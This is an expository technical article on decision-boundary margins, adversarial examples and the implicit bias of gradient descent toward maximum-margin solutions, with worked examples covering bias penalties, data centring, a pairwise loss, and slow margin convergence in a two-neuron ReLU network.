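# How gradient descent can leave a classifier with a small margin and open to adversarial examples

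## Margins, gradient descent and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. Each input is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, and its decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the training examples (inputs already labelled with the correct class) fall in the right regions. Usually many boundaries would do this equally well, so a classifier can score 100% on the training set whether its boundary stays far from the examples or passes very close to them.

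The difference shows up when someone alters an input on purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change people can hardly see can make a deep neural network misclassify an image, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes an error. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) add a faint pattern to a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a whale, and the network then classifies it as a turtle. They also found that the change needed to fool GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier from Google, averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values).

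### Distance to the boundary

The input margin of an example is the smallest distance the input must move to change the prediction. "Margin" on its own means the input margin throughout. Distance is Euclidean, although other measures are also used and can lead to different conclusions.

For a linear classifier the input margin has an exact formula. With two classes, +1 and −1, such a classifier computes

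f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x multiplies each input number by its own weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant, the bias. The prediction is +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. A perturbation r reaches that surface when w·r = −f(x). Among perturbations of a given length, w·r is largest in size when r points along w or directly against it, and its size is then ‖w‖ ‖r‖, the product of the two lengths. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)| / ‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length does. Hence

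input margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (3, −1), the output is 9 − 4 = 5. The length of w is also 5, so the margin is 5/5 = 1. The shortest step to the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which ends at (2.4, −1.8), where the output is zero.

A neural network passes its input through several layers of such weighted sums with a nonlinear function in between. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. The boundary is then no longer flat, and *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) treats the exact distance to it as intractable. The usual substitute is to replace the network near x by the linear function that matches its value and slope there. The gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the output changes with each input number, takes over the role of w:

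input margin ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

With more than two classes, f is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival, and we take the smallest result the formula gives across all rivals. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies this formula repeatedly. It steps to where the linear approximation of f reaches zero, computes a new gradient there, and continues until the label changes.

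The one-step estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. For example, x³ and √x both equal 1 at x = 1 and reach zero at x = 0, so the true distance is 1 in each case, but the formula gives 1/3 for x³ and 2 for √x.

In real networks too, the estimated distance to the boundary can be too short or too long. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, used numerical optimisation to find nearby boundary points for a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes. The estimate was too short by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the estimate was instead too long, compared with DeepFool's distances, for all ten networks on one image task,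 and was accurate only where margins were very small.

Searching along the gradient until the label flips is more reliable than using the formula. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, the search gave on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point they had found, although for 7% of the images it left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary. The length of any label-changing perturbation that a search finds is an upper limit on the margin. A small value from DeepFool therefore shows that the margin is small, but the margin may also be small when the value is large, because the search can miss a shorter perturbation.

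### One direction is enough

The directional margin is the distance to the boundary when the input may move only along a given direction or within a given subspace. For a linear classifier and a direction v of length 1, it is |w·x + b| / |w·v|. In the example above, it is 5/3 along the first coordinate and 5/4 along the second, and it is infinite along (4, −3) because moving that way does not change the output. For a subspace, the denominator is the length of the part of w that lies inside the subspace. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) uses the same idea for networks, with the gradient in place of w.

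The warning about curvature also applies here. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a lower bound on the directional margin whose formula subtracts the linear substitute's error from the gap between the two class scores before dividing by the slopes. The bound is therefore useless when the error is as large as the gap.

The input margin is the smallest of all the directional margins, so a classifier can be stable in almost every direction and still be easy to attack, since an attacker can choose the direction and needs only one. This is why random noise is a poor test of vulnerability. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear classifier. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the weights have average size m. Changing every pixel by 0.25, with the same sign as its weight, raises the output by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m.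 With random signs the contributions mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size the typical change is about 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m. The two perturbations have the same length, but the first changes the output 28 times as much. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the ratio is close to 390.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a test on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. A person can still read the shifted digits. In a photograph, shifting each value by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer.

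Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how much the margin can differ between directions. They generated data in 100 dimensions, in which one direction carried the label and the other 99 held only noise, and trained a network with ten hidden layers until it made no test errors. The median directional margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 within the 99 noise dimensions, and 27.9 within a randomly chosen three-dimensional subspace. The small margin along the informative direction is appropriate, because moving along that direction turns one class into the other. A small directional margin becomes a problem when the direction means nothing to a person.

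### Three quantities that share a name

Mouton and colleagues complain that researchers use "margin" for different things without distinguishing them. This habit causes much of the confusion about training and robustness. Two margins besides the input margin matter here.

The output margin of an example is its label, +1 or −1, times the raw output f(x). It is positive when the classification is correct. The parameter-space margin is the smallest output margin over the whole training set after scaling all the weights, treated as a single vector, to length 1.

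The only training example in the table is the point x = (3, −1) with label +1. The two-layer classifiers compute u·x and then multiply the result by a second weight a.

| Classifier | Output margin | Input margin | Parameter-space margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, w = (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One layer, w = (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Two layers, u = (3, 4), a = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Two layers, u = (3, 4)/√5, a = √5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

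Doubling all the weights of the linear classifier doubles the output margin but leaves the boundary unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the distance formula both double. A large output margin is therefore no evidence of a large input margin. The classifiers in the last two rows compute the same function but have different parameter-space margins, because the second spreads its weight more evenly over the layers and produces the same output from a weight vector with a smaller norm. In a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest input margin over the training set equals the parameter-space margin, but this equality no longer holds with two layers.

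### Why the weights keep growing

Training uses a loss, which measures how badly the classifier is doing. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. With two classes it becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−q)), where q is the output margin. This loss shrinks as q grows, from about 0.0067 at q = 5 to about 0.000045 at q = 10, but it never reaches zero.

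Gradient descent lowers the total loss L in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η is the step size. Practical training usually computes the gradient on a random batch of examples at a time, which makes it stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth curve.

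Once a classifier gets every training example right, all the output margins are positive, so lengthening the weights without changing their direction would raise every margin and lower the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent with small enough steps makes the weights grow without limit. If some weight vector separates the two classes, then at any finite w the loss slopes downward in the direction of that separator, because every example contributes a strictly negative term to the slope. So the gradient is never zero at a finite w. Since gradient descent does drive the gradient to zero, the weights can't stay bounded.

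The same growth occurs in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. The training error was 0% after 2,000 passes through the data, but over the next 2,000 passes the length of the weights still rose from 25.9 to 27.5, while the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003.

### Which boundary gradient descent chooses

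Growth in length alone does not move a linear boundary. What matters for predictions is the direction of the weights, and gradient descent could in principle stop turning as soon as it had found any direction that separates the data. It does not. Soudry and colleagues proved that on linearly separable data, with a loss whose tail is exponential like that of the logistic loss, the weights after t steps have the form

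w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) grows so much more slowly than log t that it has no effect on the final direction. The vector ŵ is the shortest w for which every example has an output margin of at least 1. When the worst-classified example has an output margin of exactly 1, its distance to the boundary is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest such w has the widest margin. It is the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. The result holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size, though the approach is only logarithmic in the number of steps. It concerns classifiers without a bias, and a similar theorem covers several classes.

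The preference for a wide margin comes from the training method, not from any term in the loss. Such a preference among solutions that all fit the data is called implicit bias.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so an example with output margin q contributes to the gradient with a strength of roughly exp(−q). If two examples have output margins of 1 and 2 when the weights have length 1, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second. When the weights have grown to length 10, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Late in training, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the worst-classified examples, which are the ones nearest the boundary. As the weights keep growing, the contributions from these examples accumulate and everything from earlier in training becomes negligible by comparison. The resulting weight vector satisfies the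 conditions that define the maximum-margin classifier.

### Networks with several layers

The corresponding result for deeper networks requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^k for some fixed k. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with k equal to the number of layers. A two-layer ReLU network is still homogeneous if its hidden neurons have biases. Biases in deeper layers break homogeneity, as do skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers.

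The theorem comes from two papers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider a homogeneous network under gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss. They assume that at some moment the total loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. They prove that from then on, a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights also converges, which Lyu and Li had not shown. For some smooth homogeneous functions outside Ji and Telgarsky's assumptions, the direction circles forever.

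The limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the following problem: find the shortest list of weights θ that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1. Solving this problem completely would maximise the parameter-space margin. A KKT point only has to meet the first-order conditions for a solution (the letters stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). For a smooth network with output f(x; θ), these require that

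θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights, yᵢ is the label of example i, and the coefficients λᵢ are never negative and are zero for every example whose output margin exceeds 1. Once again only the worst-classified examples count.

Lyu and Li derive this condition by splitting the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Turning always raises the smoothed margin by at least a certain amount, and the margin has an upper bound, so there must be moments when turning is very slow compared with lengthening. At those moments the gradient points almost exactly along the weights, as in the equation above.

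In a linear classifier, a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem is the optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) show in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow also converges to an optimum in fully connected networks with linear layers. For two-layer ReLU networks, they construct training data on which gradient flow, from a random start, has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum, so arbitrarily small changes to the weights would give a larger parameter-space margin. It is therefore imprecise to say that gradient descent maximises the margin in ReLU networks, even when this means the parameter-space margin.

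Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. The original result for finite steps required smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, proved a version for stochastic training of ReLU-type networks with a constant step size. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cover two optimisers popular for training large models and find that each favours a different kind of parameter-space margin. Homogeneity remains the main restriction. However, in an experiment by Ji and Telgarsky, the output margins of a DenseNet, divided by the size of its weights, also stabilised during training, even though the network has biases and skip connections. The behaviour may well extend beyond the proven cases.

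### The puzzle

These results seem to predict robust classifiers, and the two kinds of margin are even directly linked. If the weights of a fully connected ReLU network are scaled to total length 1, no layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A change of length r in the input then changes the output by at most r, so every input margin is at least as large as the parameter-space margin. Lyu and Li cite this bound as a reason to expect longer training to improve robustness, and in their experiments on images it noticeably enlarged the input margins.

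But the bound is only a lower limit on the input margin, and it can be very small. If a network needs weights with a large norm to fit its examples, its parameter-space margin is small even at the optimum, and the bound then permits input margins far smaller than the data would allow. Gradient descent can therefore maximise the parameter-space margin and still leave small input margins. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) argue in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a large parameter-space margin can even conflict with robustness to input changes. On GoogLeNet, perturbations of about 0.2% of the image's norm changed the label, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves as much room as possible around each example.

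## A linear classifier on data far from the origin

The two kinds of margin can differ even in a linear classifier if it has a bias. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) show in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss can then end with a far smaller input margin than the data allow. Their theorem concerns training data on a flat subspace that does not pass through the origin, such as the line of points whose second coordinate is 1.

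### A hidden penalty on the bias

The usual way to give a linear classifier a bias is to append a coordinate that always equals 1 to every input. The bias b is the weight on that coordinate, and gradient descent updates it like any other weight. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues on classifiers without a bias applies to these lengthened inputs. The weights therefore converge in direction to the solution of this problem:

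minimise ‖w‖² + b², subject to w·x + b ≥ 1 for every positive example and w·x + b ≤ −1 for every negative one.

The true maximum-margin classifier minimises ‖w‖² alone under the same constraints, as Soudry and colleagues point out. The input margin of either solution is 1/‖w‖, which does not depend directly on b, but gradient descent in effect penalises a large bias. In the lengthened space the boundary has to pass through the origin, and among such boundaries gradient descent finds the one with the widest margin. This parameter-space margin is a distance that includes changes in the constant coordinate, even though changing an input cannot change that coordinate.

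Suppose the training data are one positive point at (11, 1) and one negative point at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, with w = (1, 0), b = −10 and a margin of 1. In the penalised problem both constraints hold with equality, and subtracting one from the other gives a first weight of 1. The second weight and the bias must then add up to −10. Both points have a second coordinate of 1, so only this sum affects the classifier's output on them. The penalty is smallest when the two are equal, because the sum of their squares is then 25 + 25 = 50, compared with 100 if the bias alone is −10. The limit of gradient descent is therefore w = (1, −5) and b = −5, with a margin of 1/√26, or about 0.196.

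The parameter-space margin of this solution is 1/√51, about 0.14, compared with 1/√101, about 0.10, for the boundary with the largest input margin. Gradient descent maximises the parameter-space margin, so it converges to this solution even though its input margin is only a fifth as large.

Both boundaries cross the line through the two points at (10, 1), but the trained one crosses it at an angle of about 11° instead of a right angle. Both classifiers give the same label to every point whose second coordinate is 1, so no test on data of this kind would show a difference. However, the trained classifier's output also depends on the second coordinate, which is the same for both classes and carries no information about the label. If the positive point moves from (11, 1) to (11, 1.2), the trained classifier's output becomes 11 − 6 − 5 = 0, and moving the point any further in that direction flips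 its label.

Let x be the positive point and z the negative one, and let p and q be the probabilities that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label for each. A gradient descent step of size η adds η(px − qz) to w and η(p − q) to b. The ideal direction for w is x − z, but Nar and colleagues observe that the steps usually do not have this direction, since that requires p = q. When p and q differ, the second weight changes by η(p − q), the same amount as the bias.

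If the second weight and the bias both start at zero, they stay equal throughout training. To classify both points correctly, each must then be negative and between 4.5 and 5.5 times as large in magnitude as the first weight. Of all the boundaries that meet this condition, the one that training converges to has the widest margin. With this start, the margin therefore never exceeds 0.196, and stopping early cannot widen it.

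### The bound for data on a flat subspace

Theorem 1 of Nar and colleagues extends this to any linearly separable data on a flat subspace. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be off-subspace directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. All the training points have the same coordinate along any one of these directions, and Δₖ is their shared coordinate along rₖ. Let γ be the best possible margin, and let w and B be the weights and bias that solve the penalised problem. Then

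input margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δₖ²).

The proof starts from the KKT conditions. Call the positive examples xᵢ and the negative ones zⱼ. At the solution there are coefficients λᵢ and μⱼ, none of them negative, such that

w = Σ λᵢxᵢ − Σ μⱼzⱼ and B = Σ λᵢ − Σ μⱼ.

The equation for B is the equation for w applied to the constant coordinate. In the two-point example, the coefficients are 23 and 28, which give w = 23 × (11, 1) − 28 × (9, 1) = (1, −5) and B = 23 − 28 = −5.

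Now take the part of w along rₖ. Every example contributes the same coordinate Δₖ, so

w·rₖ = Δₖ (Σ λᵢ − Σ μⱼ) = BΔₖ.

The weights therefore have a component BΔₖ along every off-subspace direction, even though these directions do not help to separate the classes. Let u be the rest of w. Since u is at right angles to every rₖ, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + B² Σ Δₖ².

We still need a lower bound on the length of u. The constraints require the outputs of any positive and any negative example to differ by at least 2, so w·(xᵢ − zⱼ) ≥ 2. The shared coordinates cancel in xᵢ − zⱼ, leaving no component outside the subspace, so u·(xᵢ − zⱼ) ≥ 2 as well. The shortest vector with this property is the weight vector of the maximum-margin classifier, whose length is 1/γ. Hence ‖u‖ ≥ 1/γ. Substituting this into the formula for ‖w‖² gives the bound, since the input margin is 1/‖w‖.

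In the two-point example, γ = 1, B = −5 and the only Δ is 1, so the bound and the margin are both 1/√26. In general, the margin can be smaller than the bound, because the penalty on the bias can also tilt u within the subspace.

Corollary 1 is meant for data that lie near a flat subspace instead of exactly on it. It assumes that along each rₖ, every positive example has a coordinate of at least Δₖ and every negative example has a coordinate of at most Δₖ. Under this assumption, the margin is at most 1/√(B² Σ Δₖ²). The corollary does not compare the margin to γ.

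The corollary is false as printed. Its proof shows that w·rₖ ≥ BΔₖ and then squares both sides, which is only valid if BΔₖ is not negative. A counterexample in one dimension has a positive point at 11 and a negative point at 9. The penalised problem gives w = 1 and B = −10, with a margin of 1. The assumptions hold with Δ = 10, but the formula implies that the margin is at most 0.01. Adding the condition that no product BΔₖ is negative makes the corollary correct. Nar and colleagues use the corollary to argue that shifting a set of points away from the origin can greatly change its margin, and the two-point example supports that conclusion without the corollary.

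### Length of the offset and number of dimensions

In Remark 1, Nar and colleagues conclude that a poor margin becomes more likely as the dimension of the data falls relative to that of the input space, because there are then more off-subspace directions and so more terms in the sum Σ Δₖ². Their conclusion would follow if B stayed the same, but B also depends on the offsets.

An independent calculation on the two-point example shows how much this matters. Replace the second coordinate of both points by D, so that they lie at (11, D) and (9, D). The first weight is still 1, and the second weight w₂ must satisfy Dw₂ + b = −10. The solution with the smallest w₂² + b² is

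w₂ = −10D/(1 + D²), b = −10/(1 + D²),

and the margin is 1/√(1 + w₂²).

| Offset D | Second weight | Bias | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 | −9.90 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.196 |
| 10 | −0.99 | −0.099 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.001 | 0.995 |

An offset of 10 raises the margin from 0.196 to 0.71, whereas it would have cut the margin to about 0.02 if B had stayed at −5. With a large offset, a small weight on the second coordinate supplies nearly all of the −10, and a small weight hardly tilts the boundary. With a very small offset, the second coordinate would need a large weight to supply much of the −10, so the bias supplies most of it. The margin is smallest in between, when the offset equals the constant coordinate.

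The table also covers the case of several off-subspace directions. All the training points share the same off-subspace part, a vector of length √(Σ Δₖ²), and we can rotate the axes so that this vector lies along one of them. The table then applies with D equal to its length. A hundred uninformative coordinates that each equal 0.1 have an offset vector of length 1, so they reduce the margin to 0.196, just as one coordinate equal to 1 does. A hundred coordinates that each equal 1 have an offset vector of length 10 and leave a margin of 0.71. Going from one such coordinate to a hundred therefore improves the margin, contrary to the remark. If all the offsets are zero, the number of uninformative coordinates has no effect.

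The position of the data within the subspace matters as well. Suppose the two points lie at a + γ and a − γ along the informative direction, with γ smaller than a. The same calculation gives

input margin = γ / √(1 + a²D²/(1 + D²)²).

With D = 1, moving the midpoint from a = 10 to a = 1,000 reduces the margin from about 20% of the best value to 0.2%. With a = 0, the margin equals the best value for any offset, because the best boundary then needs no constant term. In this two-point family, the margin falls far below the best value only if the data are far from the origin along the informative direction and the off-subspace offset is neither tiny nor comparable to that distance. Low dimension allows such an offset but does not by itself produce one.

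### Centring the data

The best possible margin does not depend on where the origin is. *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2025) describes this margin as half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. Shifting all the data by the same vector moves both hulls together, so the distance between them does not change. The weights of the maximum-margin classifier also stay the same, and only its bias changes.

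So we can subtract the mean of the training data from every input before training without losing anything. In the example, the mean is (10, 1), and the points become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The penalised problem now has the solution w = (1, 0) and b = 0, with a margin of 1. The second weight gets no gradient and keeps its starting value, but in a linear classifier the first weight eventually grows large enough to make that value negligible.

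Like cross-entropy training, most established online algorithms for linear classification, which process one example at a time, are sensitive to the position of the origin, as Ho-Nguyen and colleagues note. When the two classes form tight clusters far apart, their own shift-independent algorithm makes at most two mistakes, while the perceptron, the oldest of these online algorithms, can make arbitrarily many.

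The mean of the data always lies in their flat subspace, so centring removes every off-subspace offset and with it the extra term in Theorem 1. It does not guarantee the best margin, because the penalty on the bias remains. Suppose the original example has a third training point, a negative one at (−20, −2). The mean of the three points is (0, 0), so the data are already centred, and they no longer lie on a line. The best margin is still 1. The penalised solution is also unchanged, because the new point has an output of −20 + 10 − 5 = −15 and easily meets its constraint. Gradient descent again ends with w = (1, −5), b = −5 and a margin of 0.196. Centring does not help here because the distant point pulls the mean away from where the classes meet, so the boundary there still needs a large bias.

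### A larger constant coordinate

Appending a larger constant to the inputs also directly weakens the penalty on the bias. If the appended coordinate is s instead of 1, a weight of b/s produces a bias of b, and the penalty falls from b² to b²/s². In the two-point example, the second weight becomes −10/(1 + s²). The margin is 0.71 with s = 3 and 0.995 with s = 10. Dividing all the inputs by 10 and keeping the constant at 1 gives the same fraction of the best margin as s = 10, so the result also depends on the units of the data.

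In *Online Learning of Approximate Maximum p-Norm Margin Classifiers with Bias*, Ishibashi, Hatano and Takeda analyse the common choice of setting the constant to R, the length of the longest input. Any boundary that separates the classes passes within a distance R of the origin, so the maximum-margin classifier has |b| ≤ R‖w‖. Its bias penalty b²/R² is then at most ‖w‖², so the squared weight length of the trained boundary is at most twice the minimum. The input margin is therefore at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the best. A constant of 3R raises this guarantee to 95%. Unlike centring, setting the constant this way also covers the three-point example. Ishibashi and colleagues derive a guarantee of one half for margins measured relative to the size of the inputs, and warn that even a constant-factor loss can affect predictions in practice.

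A larger constant slows training. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) proves convergence to the penalised solution for step sizes up to 1/(R² + s²). In the two-point example, that limit is 1/123 for s = 1 and about 1/10,000 for s = 100.

Giving the bias its own, larger step size has the same effect as changing the constant. Mor and Carmon put the required factor at s, but it should be s², because the constant multiplies the gradient of its weight and then multiplies the weight itself to give the bias. In the example, if the bias takes steps 10 times as large as those of the other weights, it ends up 10 times as large as the second weight, and the margin is only 0.74. Steps 100 times as large give a margin of 0.995, the same as a constant of 10.

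Standard software includes the same penalty explicitly in its objective. In the Python library scikit-learn, *LinearSVC* sets the constant with the option intercept_scaling, which defaults to 1. The underlying library, LIBLINEAR, omits the bias by default. For the two points, the widest margin without a bias is only 0.0995, with w = (1, −10). LIBLINEAR's documentation explains how to remove the b² term from some of its solvers with a few code changes. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy has no such term to remove, because the penalty comes from the updates themselves.

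### A loss on pairs of examples

Nar and colleagues propose to remove the bias from training and compare examples from opposite classes. Their loss, which they call differential training, is

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − zⱼ))),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a positive example xᵢ and a negative example zⱼ. Any shift of the data cancels in the differences, and so does every off-subspace offset. A step of gradient descent can therefore only move w within the directions that the differences span.

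Gradient descent on this loss, with small enough steps, converges in direction to the maximum-margin weights (Theorem 2). The proof treats each difference xᵢ − zⱼ as a positive example for a classifier without a bias. The result of Soudry and colleagues then implies that the weights converge in direction to the shortest w with w·(xᵢ − zⱼ) ≥ 1 for all pairs. Finding this w is the maximum-margin problem from the proof of Theorem 1 with 1 in place of 2, so the solution has the same direction and half the length. Ishibashi and colleagues had earlier proved that taking differences preserves the maximum margin, and used this in an online algorithm.

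The bias comes afterwards, from the formula

b = −½ (smallest w·xᵢ + largest w·zⱼ),

which places the boundary midway between the closest outputs of the two classes. In the two-point example the only difference is (2, 0), so w points along (1, 0). With w = (1, 0) the formula gives b = −½(11 + 9) = −10, and the margin is 1. The three-point example has the differences (2, 0) and (31, 3), and the result is again w = (1, 0), b = −10 and a margin of 1.

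The drawback is the number of pairs, since two classes of 5,000 examples each make 25 million. Nar and colleagues argue that training often needs only a small part of them. Their Theorem 3 covers classes whose separation, 2γ, is at least five times the diameter of either class. Any difference between a positive and a negative example then points roughly the right way, so one stochastic step on a single pair gives weights that separate all the training data once the formula has set the bias. Further steps are needed to widen the margin.

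Theorem 2's guarantee applies to linear classifiers. Nar and colleagues trained image networks with a squared-error version of the pairwise loss because the logarithmic version had not produced large input margins.

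## A two-neuron network whose margin improves too slowly

In the two-point example above, gradient descent converges to a boundary with a small margin, so longer training does not help. Gradient descent can also converge to the boundary with the largest margin, but too slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) prove that this happens in a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two examples, in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*.

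### Why the approach is logarithmic

Take a linear classifier, a single training example of length 1 and the exponential loss exp(−q), where q is the output margin. (The logistic loss is almost the same once q is large.) The gradient has length exp(−q), so a step of size η raises q by η exp(−q). This makes exp(q) grow by about η per step, and after t steps

q(t) ≈ ln(exp(q(0)) + ηt),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from q = 0 with η = 0.05, the output margin reaches 10 after about 440,000 steps and 20 after about 10 billion.

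With more examples, the weights follow the formula w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t) of Soudry and colleagues. For almost all data sets ρ(t) stays bounded, but it usually does not point along ŵ, so it tilts the boundary. The tilt shrinks only because ŵ ln t grows, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues prove that the gap between the margin and its best value also shrinks at least this fast, and construct data on which it shrinks no faster. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t. Halving a gap of order 1/ln t requires squaring the number of training steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

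*Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (Wang, Min and Wu, 2023) proves that the weights of a linear classifier normally turn slowly. Their direction converges no faster than 1/ln t if the training points nearest the best boundary span the same space as all the data, and if the average of those points, each multiplied by its label, does not point in the maximum-margin direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares losses whose tails fall faster or slower than an exponential, and finds that, with a fixed step size, none converges faster than a loss with an exponential tail.

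### Two neurons and two examples

The network of Smorodinsky and colleagues takes a single number x and outputs

Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

Training adjusts the two weights and two biases. The examples are x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1, so the best boundary is at x = 0 and the best margin is 1. The loss is the average of exp(−q) over the two examples.

The limit of training is a good classifier here. Once the loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, which is the only KKT point up to rescaling. At that point the network outputs x for inputs between −1 and 1, and the decision boundary is at 0. Smorodinsky and colleagues show that gradient descent with small finite steps has the same limit.

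A loss below 0.5 also means that the network classifies both examples correctly. Only the first neuron can make the output positive, so it must be active on +1, and the second must be active on −1. Either neuron may at first be active on the other example too, but the updates push its output there down until it reaches zero. From then on each neuron responds to one example only. The output margins are q₁ = w₁ + b₁ for the example +1 and q₂ = b₂ − w₂ for the example −1, and each step makes these changes:

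- w₁ and b₁ both rise by ½η exp(−q₁);
- b₂ rises and w₂ falls by ½η exp(−q₂).

Each output margin therefore grows by the one-example rule above, roughly as ln t. The boundary lies where the two neurons have equal outputs:

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Logarithmic growth of the weights does not settle how fast x* approaches zero, because the biases could in principle become equal quickly. They don't, because w₁ and b₁ always change by the same amount, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant. So does w₂ + b₂. The numerator can be written as

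b₂ − b₁ = ½(w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂) + ½(q₂ − q₁).

The first term is constant once the neurons have specialised. The second tends to zero because the example with the smaller output margin gets larger updates. The numerator therefore converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the boundary moves towards 0 only because the denominator grows like ln t.

Theorem 5.1 covers fixed step sizes up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5. In these cases, the gap between the margin and its best value of 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. The exceptions are starting points where the constant is zero, which have probability zero under any continuous distribution.

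### A run in numbers

Suppose w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5, both biases are zero and the step size is 0.05. The neurons are specialised from the start, and the numerator approaches ½(2.5 − 0.5) = 1. The update rules give the following values.

| Steps | Loss | Boundary x* | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.136 | 0.864 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.168 | 0.832 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.872 |
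| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.038 | 0.962 |
| 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.010 | 0.990 |

The boundary starts in the best possible position, but training moves it away. At first the example −1 has an output margin of only 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the example +1, so its gradient is about seven times as large. The bias b₂ therefore grows much faster than b₁, which pushes the boundary towards +1. After about 500 steps the two output margins are nearly equal, and the boundary begins to move slowly back.

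Theorem 5.2 turns this into a guarantee at finite times. If w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3, w₂ starts between −0.5 and 0, the biases start at zero and η is at most 0.3, then for all t ≥ 7/η

x* ≥ 1 / (25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)).

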